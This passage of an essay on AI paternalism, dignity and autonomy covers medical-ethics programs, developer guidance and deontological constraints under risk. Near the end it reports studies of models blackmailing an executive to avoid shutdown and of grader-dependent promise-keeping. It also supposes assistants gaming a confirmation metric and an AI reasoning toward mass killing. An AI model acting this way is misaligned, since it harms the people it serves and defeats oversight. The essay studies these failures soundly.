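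| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| Simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is resigned to being an outcast, which the doctor puts down to depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for logical conditions that fit every correct example and no incorrect one. It works with an action's lead on each duty, which is its score minus the other action's score. According to the rule it found, an action is better if it meets any one of these conditions:

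- it leads by at least 3 on autonomy
- it trails by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on good and 1 on autonomy
- it leads by at least 1 on harm and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy
- it leads by at least 3 on good and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy.

Under the rule, the worker should try again if the patient's refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal. The rule was learned from four of the dilemma's 18 possible combinations of scores, and it also gave the answers that ethicists would give for the other 14.

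This rule is a numerical form of soft paternalism. Accepting a fully autonomous refusal always scores 3 points higher on autonomy than the alternative, which is enough for the rule to favour accepting it even if the patient will die. When the rule favours interfering, the worker may only talk to the patient again.

### Case A in numbers

Suppose the patient in case A would suffer some harm and lose some benefit if she skipped the medicine. Accepting her refusal then scores −1 on both harm and good, and trying again scores +1 on both.

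If she understands the risk and would rather stay alert enough to read, accepting her decision scores +2 on autonomy. That option trails trying again by 2 on harm and 2 on good but leads by 3 on autonomy, so the program recommends accepting. If she has mistaken the medicine for a different one, accepting scores only +1 on autonomy. Trying again then leads by 2 on harm and trails by 2 on autonomy, so the program recommends trying again.

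A single point on the autonomy score therefore reverses the advice, and the program can't set that score itself, so a person has to judge how autonomous the refusal is. She complains of drowsiness from medication. Effects of medication are on the list of inner constraints, so a strict worker could lower her autonomy score because of the reason she gives for refusing. A worker could also decide that a young patient's values will probably change. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whose judgments Anderson and colleagues drew on, argued that patients need to show better understanding when more is at stake. If a worker follows that advice, the danger of refusing also lowers the autonomy score, so the danger counts twice.

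The drowsiness also exposes a gap in the 18 combinations, since in all of them the treatment either improves the patient's life or makes no difference to it. If the drowsiness left this patient unable to read, accepting her refusal might score +2 on good and trying again −2. Suppose she has also mistaken the medicine for another, so her refusal isn't fully autonomous. Trying again is better under the rule's condition on harm, because it leads by 2 on harm and trails by only 2 on autonomy. Accepting is better under the condition on good, because it leads by 4 on good, so the rule ranks each action above the other. Anderson and colleagues expected to refine the rule as new cases came up, and here they would need an ethicist to say what the answer should be.

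### From an adviser to a robot

MedEthEx only gives advice, but the Andersons also used its rule in EthEl, an elder-care system that acts on its own. EthEl reminds patients to take their medicine and decides when to tell an overseer, usually a doctor, that someone has refused. It tells the overseer in cases where MedEthEx would advise trying again. In EthEl, the scores for harm and good grow over time, at a rate that depends on the figures the overseer enters.

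A simplified example shows how much those figures matter. Suppose a missed dose could do considerable harm, scored as 2, after eight hours, and the score rises steadily from zero. After two hours, telling the doctor scores +0.5 on harm and keeping quiet scores −0.5. With that lead of 1, the system tells the doctor if the refusal isn't fully autonomous. If the overseer had entered "some" harm, scored as 1, the system would wait four hours instead of two.

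Even the required lead of 1 is partly an accident of the training cases, in which the two actions always differed by 0, 2 or 4 points on harm. A required lead of 2 would have fitted those cases just as well, but it would double the wait when scores rise gradually.

The robot Nao, which ran a simple version of case A, used a rule that allows interference more readily than MedEthEx does. According to Scientific American, the rule is that a robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously reduce the patient's welfare. This version omits the condition that the refusal be less than fully autonomous, so the robot could e-mail the doctor about an informed refusal that a nurse following MedEthEx would accept.

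This is a mild and defensible kind of hard paternalism. A robot that can't judge how well a patient understands has some reason to pass the question to someone who can. But the patient may not have wanted the doctor to know, and the doctor may simply press her harder.

The Andersons also thought that machines shouldn't make their own decisions where ethicists disagree. That seems sensible, but ethicists disagree about hard paternalism itself, so the rule leaves out a large part of the problem. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, describes a later algorithm from the Technical University of Munich that covers a range of dilemmas in hospitals and similar institutions. It too gives advice and leaves the decision to people.

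### Asking the patient instead of the experts

Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, objected to relying on experts at all. Ethicists disagree more than experts in most other fields do, and in a liberal democracy people have the right to choose their own idea of a good life. She also thought the three duties were too coarse, because they don't separate physical health from mental well-being and leave out privacy. Once the program has learned its rule, it applies the same rule to everyone.

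Misselhorn proposed a robot that learns how its own user weighs these values. During setup, it would present the user with everyday conflicts and ask what it should do, such as how soon to check on someone who hasn't moved for a while. A woman who is afraid of falling may want it to come quickly, while her neighbour would find that annoying. The robot would keep updating its model of the user from the user's feedback on its decisions. Nobody had built such a system when Misselhorn wrote.

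One objection is that some old people ask for too little treatment because they feel useless and think they don't deserve it. Misselhorn would discuss this with them in interviews and focus groups rather than let experts decide for them.

Her design would help in case A, because the robot could learn that this patient values reading more than a moderate gain in health. But the robot couldn't tell from answers given during setup whether today's refusal is based on a mix-up about the medicine, so it would have to ask the patient.

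### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Developers of general assistants can't list 18 cases in advance, so they give their models written guidance. Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, in January 2026 and uses it in training. It says Claude should treat people "as intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". If someone plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude may express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs.

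Anthropic also wants Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. One way it tries to do both is by accepting forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can just provide it. That changes if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that relying on it isn't in her interest.

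In case D, this would let Claude write the whole message for a user who just wants it done, and encourage a user who hopes to get better at apologising to find her own words. But paternalism could return if a model readily infers that users want to improve, because it might then start giving writing lessons to people who never asked for them.

The guidance on influence is stricter. Askell and colleagues treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is trying to influence someone in ways it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing", or expects the person to be upset on finding out. Hiding the pill in the yogurt clearly fails this test, while truthfully telling the patient that the medicine works better with food passes. The test works less well if the influence has already changed what the person objects to, as with the woman who was grateful that her assistant had soothed her out of her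 diet.

Askell and colleagues also describe a patient who wants to discuss a diagnosis without hearing how likely the treatment is to work. They suggest that Claude gently find out what the patient wants to know. The case is awkward for a soft paternalist, who would normally interfere with an uninformed choice, because this patient has chosen to be uninformed and telling him the odds anyway would override that choice.

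OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's document on how its models should behave. Benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models follow a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A small set of hard rules covers things like serious physical harm, and extra safeguards apply to users under 18. Most other guidelines are defaults that users or developers can change.

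OpenAI cites respect for human autonomy as its reason. If its models followed only the instructions it thought good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first asking the user to justify the business.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised this guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company wants models to understand people's values well enough to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the update added defaults for supporting human agency, which means strengthening people's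 ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

If these defaults work like OpenAI's others, a user can turn them off. That respects her choice, but the user in case D could then remove the protection with a single sentence, such as "don't teach me, just write it". Someone who wants to defer would be glad of this option, but someone who is slowly losing her confidence might use it too.

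Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That is a weakness in guidance on overriding a person's choice, because easy cases, such as whether to let a user order dessert, don't need guidance.

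Anthropic asks Claude to care about a user's long-term good, while OpenAI asks its models to follow the user's intent. In most ordinary cases, models following either approach would probably help, mention any serious risk and leave the decision to the user. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### Guidance that a person has authorised

People can avoid some of this conflict by telling an AI in advance how firmly to guide them. An assistant that nags a man to go running because he asked it to is giving what *Positive Alignment* calls "consented guidance", but sending him the same messages because his insurer wants him fitter would be "technocratic imposition".

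This distinction is clear while the person still wants the guidance. But suppose a man with a gambling problem asks his assistant in January to block betting sites on his phone until June, even if he later begs for access. One night in March, he asks it to unblock them.

Odysseus made a similar arrangement when he wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he asked to be released. They were right to obey the earlier order, because he had predicted his plea and would be free again once the ship passed the island.

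The gambler is in the same position if he has just been paid and wants to win back last month's losses. But he might want the block lifted because it stops him from doing his new job testing websites. He didn't foresee this in January, so his earlier instruction gives the assistant much less authority to refuse.

Medical consent usually works differently, since a patient who agreed to a treatment last week can withdraw today. If the gambler could do the same, guidance would become imposition as soon as he objected, and his January instruction would have been useless. But if the earlier instruction always took priority, people could commit themselves for years to plans they had come to hate.

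A reasonable compromise is to let him cancel after a delay of perhaps three days. Many cravings will have passed by then, but a considered decision should last. The delay is easy to justify to a soft paternalist because it helps show whether the request is really his own. He could agree to the delay in January, along with an end date and perhaps the name of a friend to consult. The assistant would also restrain him less if it only refused to help him bet and left him able to remove the block himself.

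Suppose he waits three days, talks to his sister and still wants the sites back. He knows what he lost last year and remembers what he asked for. A soft paternalist now has no reason to keep the block, since his choice is informed and his own. Someone who takes promises to oneself more seriously could answer that keeping it isn't paternalistic, because the assistant is enforcing a rule he made. That answer is stronger if the block has a month left than if it has ten years.

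The developers' rules don't settle the matter. OpenAI's chain of command ranks instructions by who gave them, and he gave both. Anthropic's rule about reliance depends on what he would endorse on reflection, but he reflected in both January and March.

### What facts about competence and consent can decide

Many arguments about overriding someone depend on facts that a short conversation could uncover. In case A, a nurse would want to know:

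- whether the patient can explain in her own words what the medicine does and what could happen without it
- whether she gives the same answer on another day, when the drowsiness has worn off
- whether anyone is pressing her to refuse, or she is worried about the cost
- whether she has ever asked for someone to hold her to the treatment, and whether she knew about the drowsiness when she did.

If she understands the risk, gives the same answer each time, is under no pressure and has made no such request, a soft paternalist would tell the robot to stop. If she is confused, almost everyone would want it to explain again. If she can't follow the explanation at all, the robot should call someone with the authority to decide for her. Unlike Nao, a robot with a modern language model could ask these questions itself. A person should probably still check its conclusion before anyone acts on it.

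People could agree on all of a patient's answers and still disagree about how well she has to understand. The standard has to be low enough that doctors can't overrule almost anyone, but high enough to protect people who are confused. People could also disagree about whether her fear is irrational. If she refuses a medicine because her mother died while taking it, one doctor might consider that a phobia and another might consider it sensible caution.

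The disagreement about hard paternalism would remain even if they settled those questions. Suppose the patient passes every check, wants to spend her time reading, and will probably die within a year without the medicine. A hard paternalist thinks saving her life justifies deceiving her, or at least pressing her until she gives in, while a soft paternalist thinks the risk is hers to take. In the training case, Anderson and colleagues sided with the man who refused an antibiotic for religious reasons, but Nao, following its version of the rule, would have e-mailed his doctor.

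## Whether dignity and autonomy can be written as objectives

MedEthEx weighed a patient's autonomy against her health using a score for each, but a person had to choose the score for her refusal of treatment. An assistant that holds millions of conversations can't wait for a person to do this each time, so its developers need a way to build dignity and autonomy into the system. They could write the two values as objectives, or as constraints that limit what the system may do whatever its objective, but in both cases they have to know what "dignity" and "autonomy" mean.

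### What "dignity" means

Kant held that every person has a worth "exalted above all price", and *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment* (Mougan and Brand, 2023) cites this phrase against judging AI systems by their total benefit. Because everyone has this worth equally and nobody can lose it, an AI can fail to respect it but can't increase it. *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Ulgen, 2017) traces dignity in Kant to people's part in making the moral rules that bind them. On that reading, an AI that gave people excellent rules would still leave out their part in making them.

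The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats dignity as a rank that societies once kept for nobles and modern law gives to everyone. Humiliating people violates their dignity in this sense. A care robot would do so by reading out a patient's bowel chart in front of her visitors, even if it did her no other harm. Customs about what is humiliating vary, so the robot would have to learn the local ones.

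Martha Nussbaum holds that a life worthy of human dignity requires at least a minimum of each capability on her list. Amanda Sharkey used Nussbaum's account in 2014 to assess robots for older people, after noting that writers on care used "dignity" in contradictory ways. She concluded that a robot could support dignity by letting a frail person do more, or damage it by cutting them off from something essential. For example, a lifting robot lets a man get out of bed without waiting for a nurse, but if the care home then employs fewer nurses, he may lose most of his conversation.

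In a 2003 editorial, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept in medical ethics, one that "means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy". But a man with advanced dementia may be unable to decide anything about his care, and a nurse who mocks him still wrongs him. Macklin could answer that the nurse fails to respect him as a person. That seems true, but then respect for persons covers more than autonomy, so developers can't work on autonomy alone and still have to work out what else such respect covers.

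Official documents haven't settled what dignity means. The European Union's expert group on AI wrote in its 2019 guidelines that respect for dignity rules out treating people merely as objects to be "sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". A hospital rightly sorts emergency patients by urgency, so the rule depends on the word "merely", as Kant's formula did. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires states to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy". Its drafters apparently thought, unlike Macklin, that dignity and autonomy were different things, but they left the choice of measures to each state.

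The Holy See's 2025 note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, bases human dignity on each person's creation in the image of God, not on skills or achievements. According to Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues in *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, the 2026 papal encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* insists that consequential moral decisions remain a human responsibility.

All these authors would presumably condemn the robot that reads out the bowel chart, though for different reasons. A developer can therefore forbid clear violations without a complete theory of dignity. Making dignity an objective requires more, because a system that maximises it has to rank all the outcomes it might bring about, including those on which the theories disagree.

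### Using one person to save two

Suppose a developer tells an AI to minimise the number of people whom anyone uses merely as a means. The AI learns that two fraudsters are each about to trick a pensioner out of his savings. It can stop both, but only by tricking an uninvolved bank clerk into a security breach that will get her fired. One victim is fewer than two, so the AI tricks the clerk. It has followed its objective exactly by using someone merely as a means.

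Robert Nozick rejected this kind of aim, a "utilitarianism of rights". LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* illustrates it with someone who knowingly punishes an innocent man to stop a mob from violating even more people's rights. Nozick saw rights as side constraints, which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that you may not kill one person even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three.

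Nozick's reason was that people live separate lives. A woman may sensibly put up with a painful operation for better health later. But when officials sacrifice one man for several others, he gets nothing in return. Nozick wrote that this only "uses him and benefits the others."

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, find it puzzling to forbid using one person even when doing so would prevent more people from being used. If using a person is so bad, anyone who cares about it should want it to happen less often. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) gives the example of five people who are each about to commit a murder, and a sixth who could prevent all five murders by killing someone himself. The separateness of persons does not refute consequentialists because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they can hold that it is rational to reduce harm, whoever suffers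 it.

Some consequentialists accept the constraint and restate it in terms of outcomes. Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, argues that constraints fit best in a consequentialism whose values differ from one agent to the next. An AI built on this idea could have the objective of minimising the number of people that *it* uses. Tricking the clerk would add one to its total, while the fraudsters' victims would add nothing, so it would not trick her, which is also Nozick's answer.

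An objective that minimizes an AI's own acts of manipulation has a problem when the AI's future acts are at stake. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* considers someone who must kill one person to prevent herself from killing five. An AI that expected to manipulate five users next week could lower its total by manipulating one today, if doing so prevented the other five manipulations. The paper proposes tying the constraint to the time of the act as well as to the agent. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, instead bases it on the relation between the agent and the people she would wrong, which seems closer to how most people would explain why the AI shouldn't manipulate the one user.

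AI complicates this because one model can run as thousands of copies. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) discusses whether an AI would see itself as responsible for what its other copies do, and finds several plausible answers. If an AI counts its copies' deceptions with its own and tries to minimize the total, it could deceive one user to stop other copies from deceiving two users.

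A programmer can avoid these puzzles by having the system remove the forbidden acts first and then choose the best of the rest, as Lindner and Bentzen's rule does. This works well if the system knows which acts are forbidden.

### Constraints under risk

An AI assistant usually can't be sure whether a message will manipulate someone. Telling a grieving man "your mother would have wanted you to move on" may comfort him, or it may push him into selling her house. Even if the assistant can estimate the chance of manipulation, its developers still have to decide what chance is acceptable.

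If any chance of violating the constraint rules a message out, the assistant can hardly say anything. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, notes that almost any act might break a promise the agent made long ago and forgot. If the constraint applies only when a violation is certain, it will almost never apply. The obvious compromise is to rule a message out only when the chance of a violation exceeds some threshold, such as 1%.

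Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, found a problem with thresholds. Suppose an assistant wants to send messages to two users, and each message has an independent 0.6% chance of manipulating its recipient. Each passes the 1% threshold. But the chance that at least one of them manipulates somebody is

1 − (1 − 0.006)² ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2%, so the rule permits each message and forbids sending both. For a hundred such messages, the chance is about 45%.

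In their own example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. Under his moral theory, he should shoot a murderer but never an innocent person, and either skier may be innocent because he is unaware of the danger. If each skier's chance of innocence is just below the threshold at which shooting is forbidden, the marksman may shoot either one but not both, because the risk of killing at least one innocent person would be too high. Judging each shot separately would permit both, but if he could hit both skiers with one bullet, that single shot would break the rule, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

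Aboodi, Borer and Enoch answered that the threshold should apply separately to each possible victim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains. Each user in the example faces a 0.6% risk, so the assistant may send both messages. But the problem returns when the same person faces several risks, as may happen when a companion chatbot talks to one user every night. Huemer also objected that this rule allows many risks just below the threshold but forbids one just above it. A company could expose a million users to a 0.9% risk each, which would mean about 9,000 victims, but could not expose one user to a 1.1% risk.

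Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to show that a probability threshold needn't be arbitrary. Suppose a man has tickets for a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. He thinks keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any loss. If there is at least a 50% chance that he promised, he should paint, because painting is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of result, and more likely to reach some levels.

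A 50% threshold is very lax, since it would let a judge punish a defendant with a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney allows that there may be other grounds for stricter principles. In the skier case, he judges each choice separately, even if the marksman carries out two choices with a single bullet. But if the marksman must shoot both skiers or neither, he has only one choice, and its risk is too high. He may therefore shoot both with one bullet only if he could also have shot them one at a time. Tarsney admits this is very counterintuitive, but he thinks people who believe in absolute constraints have no better option.

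To show why, Tarsney starts with an act that most people would allow, pressing a button that saves ten people but has a 1% chance of killing an innocent person. If one agent may do this, then a thousand agents may each do it, and one agent may do it a thousand times, although somebody will then almost certainly die. The agent may also press all thousand buttons at once, or one master button with the same effect. The argument ends with a button that will certainly kill ten people whose names the agent knows and save 10,000. Anyone who thinks pressing it is wrong has to reject one of the steps. Tarsney considers it least implausible to reject the step from many separate choices to a single choice.

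Releasing an AI model is a lot like pressing the master button. The assistant chooses each message separately, but its developers make one choice that covers them all, and they can be nearly certain that some messages will manipulate somebody. An absolute ban on manipulation would therefore forbid the release. Huemer makes a similar point about criminal courts, since any system that punishes the guilty will sometimes punish the innocent.

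*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) examines another possibility, ignoring very small chances of violating a duty. That would let an assistant speak, but a chance too small to matter in one conversation can still produce many victims over a billion conversations.

A more flexible approach gives violations a large penalty instead of forbidding them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, while saving lives can never count for more than +100, however many are saved. No number of lives can justify a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10%, because 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. If manipulation also counted as −1,000, a message with a 0.6% risk of manipulating someone would count as −6 and two such messages as −12, with no sudden jump from allowed to forbidden.

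This is probably the most workable answer for software, but it turns the constraint back into part of an objective. Somebody has to choose the figure of 1,000, and the system will take the risk whenever the expected benefit is large enough. Tarsney thinks such a view loses much of what made the constraint distinctive.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggested a test that could help choose the figure. He would accept exposing a person to a risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Pedestrians put up with some danger from cars partly because they also benefit from driving. Similarly, a user might accept a small chance that her assistant will mislead her in return for its help, but she would have no reason to accept a risk that exists only because the company earns more from longer sessions.

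### Whether a rule-bound AI would be safe

Even an AI that followed its rules perfectly could be dangerous. In one of D'Alessandro's examples, the rule is that nobody may impose serious harm on a person without her consent, which sounds harmless. But some philosophers conclude from it that having children is wrong, because everyone who is born suffers serious harm at some point and nobody consents to being born.

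A powerful AI that accepted this argument might try to persuade people to stop having children, and it might need to convince only a few leaders. It could do worse if it aimed to commit as few violations as possible over its whole existence. If it expected people to use it to settle other planets, which would lead to vast numbers of new people, it might calculate that disabling or killing everyone alive today would prevent far more violations than it caused.

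Most people who reached such a conclusion would decide that they had misunderstood the rule. D'Alessandro worries that developers can't rely on an AI to do the same. A system that deduces its duties from a few principles seems more likely to accept the conclusion than a language model, which has also learned what people think of it. But the possibility shows that a strict rule about consent doesn't make an AI safe.

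Adding absolute safety rules brings back the problem of risk. A rule against any action with more than a certain chance of causing disaster gives the AI no guidance when every option exceeds that chance. D'Alessandro points out that an AI forced to choose between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction must be able to tell which is worse. He supports further work on moral rules for AI, but thinks safety should come first when the possible catastrophe is great enough.

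### Measures that stand in for the value

Developers who choose an objective need something to measure. Suppose a company measures autonomy by the share of an assistant's decisions that its user has confirmed, since assistants that ask more often may well leave people more in charge. The company then trains an assistant to raise this share, and the assistant starts asking its user to approve even changes to punctuation. She reads the first ten requests of the day and clicks "yes" to the other 390 without reading them. The assistant scores 100%, but she has less control than before.

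This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. Confirmations indicate that people are in control as long as they read what they confirm, but training rewards whatever raises the score, even if people stop reading. The lunar lander that hovered forever to keep its options open exploited a measure of empowerment in the same way. Dignity would be no easier to protect. If a care home trained a robot to reduce complaints about humiliating treatment, the robot might score best with residents who had given up complaining.

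Totals can also hide what happens to individuals. Mougan and Brand object that common measures of fairness in machine learning add up benefits across people, whereas Kantians deny that one person's gain makes up for another's loss. A bank could meet its fairness target across all applicants and still owe one of them an explanation for turning her down. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) criticises an "optimizing mindset" among computer scientists and economists, which favours maximising preference fulfilment and often misses other parts of ethics.

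One remedy is to keep the measures but not train on them. The company could count confirmations to find assistants that never ask for one, then read some of their conversations to learn why. For delicate state, such as political beliefs, Farquhar and colleagues proposed removing the system's incentive to influence it at all. These methods can prevent some harm, but an assistant also needs to know how to treat people well.

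### Explaining the value instead of defining it

Language models may offer a way to teach machines what dignity means. Early machine ethicists had to define their terms because their programs contained no general information about people. A current model has learned from many examples how people use the word "dignity", and it can explain why a robot shouldn't read out a patient's bowel chart. Developers can therefore describe the value in ordinary language, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and let the model apply it to situations that nobody listed.

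Models can give moral advice that people respect. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on ethical dilemmas slightly higher than that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for *The New York Times*. But people also rate advice highly when it merely takes their side, so ratings are weak evidence of good judgment.

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder also tested models' consistency in 2025. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change when the researchers reworded the question. An assistant with this flaw might say "no" when a woman asks whether to report her brother's fraud, and "no" again when she asks whether to keep quiet about it. Newer models may be more consistent, but a developer who relies on a model's grasp of a word should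 check for this flaw.

D'Alessandro treats having good moral judgment and acting on it as separate requirements for moral alignment. An AI that gave moral permissibility a weight of 0.2 and the efficient use of resources a weight of 0.8 wouldn't qualify, even if it always knew which acts were permissible.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave 16 leading models control of e-mail at invented companies. In one test, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him, and some did so after acknowledging in their reasoning that it was unethical. Instructions against such behaviour made it less common but didn't stop it. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary work. Blackmail is a plain case of using someone, and the models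 that acknowledged it was unethical didn't need a better definition to recognise the problem.

In 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team found patterns inside Claude that correspond to emotions such as desperation and calm. Wimmer and colleagues report that activating the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to attempt blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The model presumably understood blackmail equally well with or without the pattern activated. Results on o3 from the same year are broadly similar, since whether a late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader would reward.

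A defender could reply that these are failures of training, not of specification. People also do things they know are wrong, and nobody concludes that they need a definition of "wrong". This seems right, and it means language models have made the problem of meaning much smaller. But training still needs some signal of success. If developers use a second model to judge whether answers respect dignity, its verdict becomes another stand-in measure. This measure is far better than a count of confirmations, but the first model may still learn to sound respectful to the judge without respecting the user.

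Wimmer and colleagues criticise Anthropic for using terms such as "safe", "harm" and "ethical" in Claude's constitution without defining them. They recommend anchoring these terms in human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also counted 17 outside commenters on the constitution and found no human rights expert among them.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights doesn't define dignity. Its first article declares all people equal in dignity, and later articles list particular rights, such as privacy. Representatives of many countries negotiated that list. Basing an AI's objectives on these rights would give critics something more definite to cite than one company's idea of harm. It would help less in ordinary conversations, since no article settles whether a chatbot may say "leaving already?" when a user says goodbye.

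The criticism is more convincing when we consider the people who have to check the model. Even if Claude can do without a definition of harm, a user with a complaint needs a standard she can hold the company to. Wimmer and colleagues point out that people trust professionals' judgment partly because professionals can lose their licences or be sued, and neither can happen to Claude.

In case D, for example, the company could say it respected its user's autonomy by writing what she asked for, and she could say that respecting her autonomy meant helping her find her own words. Both are using the word correctly, so the company's promise to respect autonomy won't settle the dispute.

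The company might settle this with a more precise rule that requires the assistant to offer that help before it writes an apology. Anyone with access to the logs could check whether it did. But if its training rewarded finished drafts, the assistant might learn to make the offer in a way that led almost everyone to say no.
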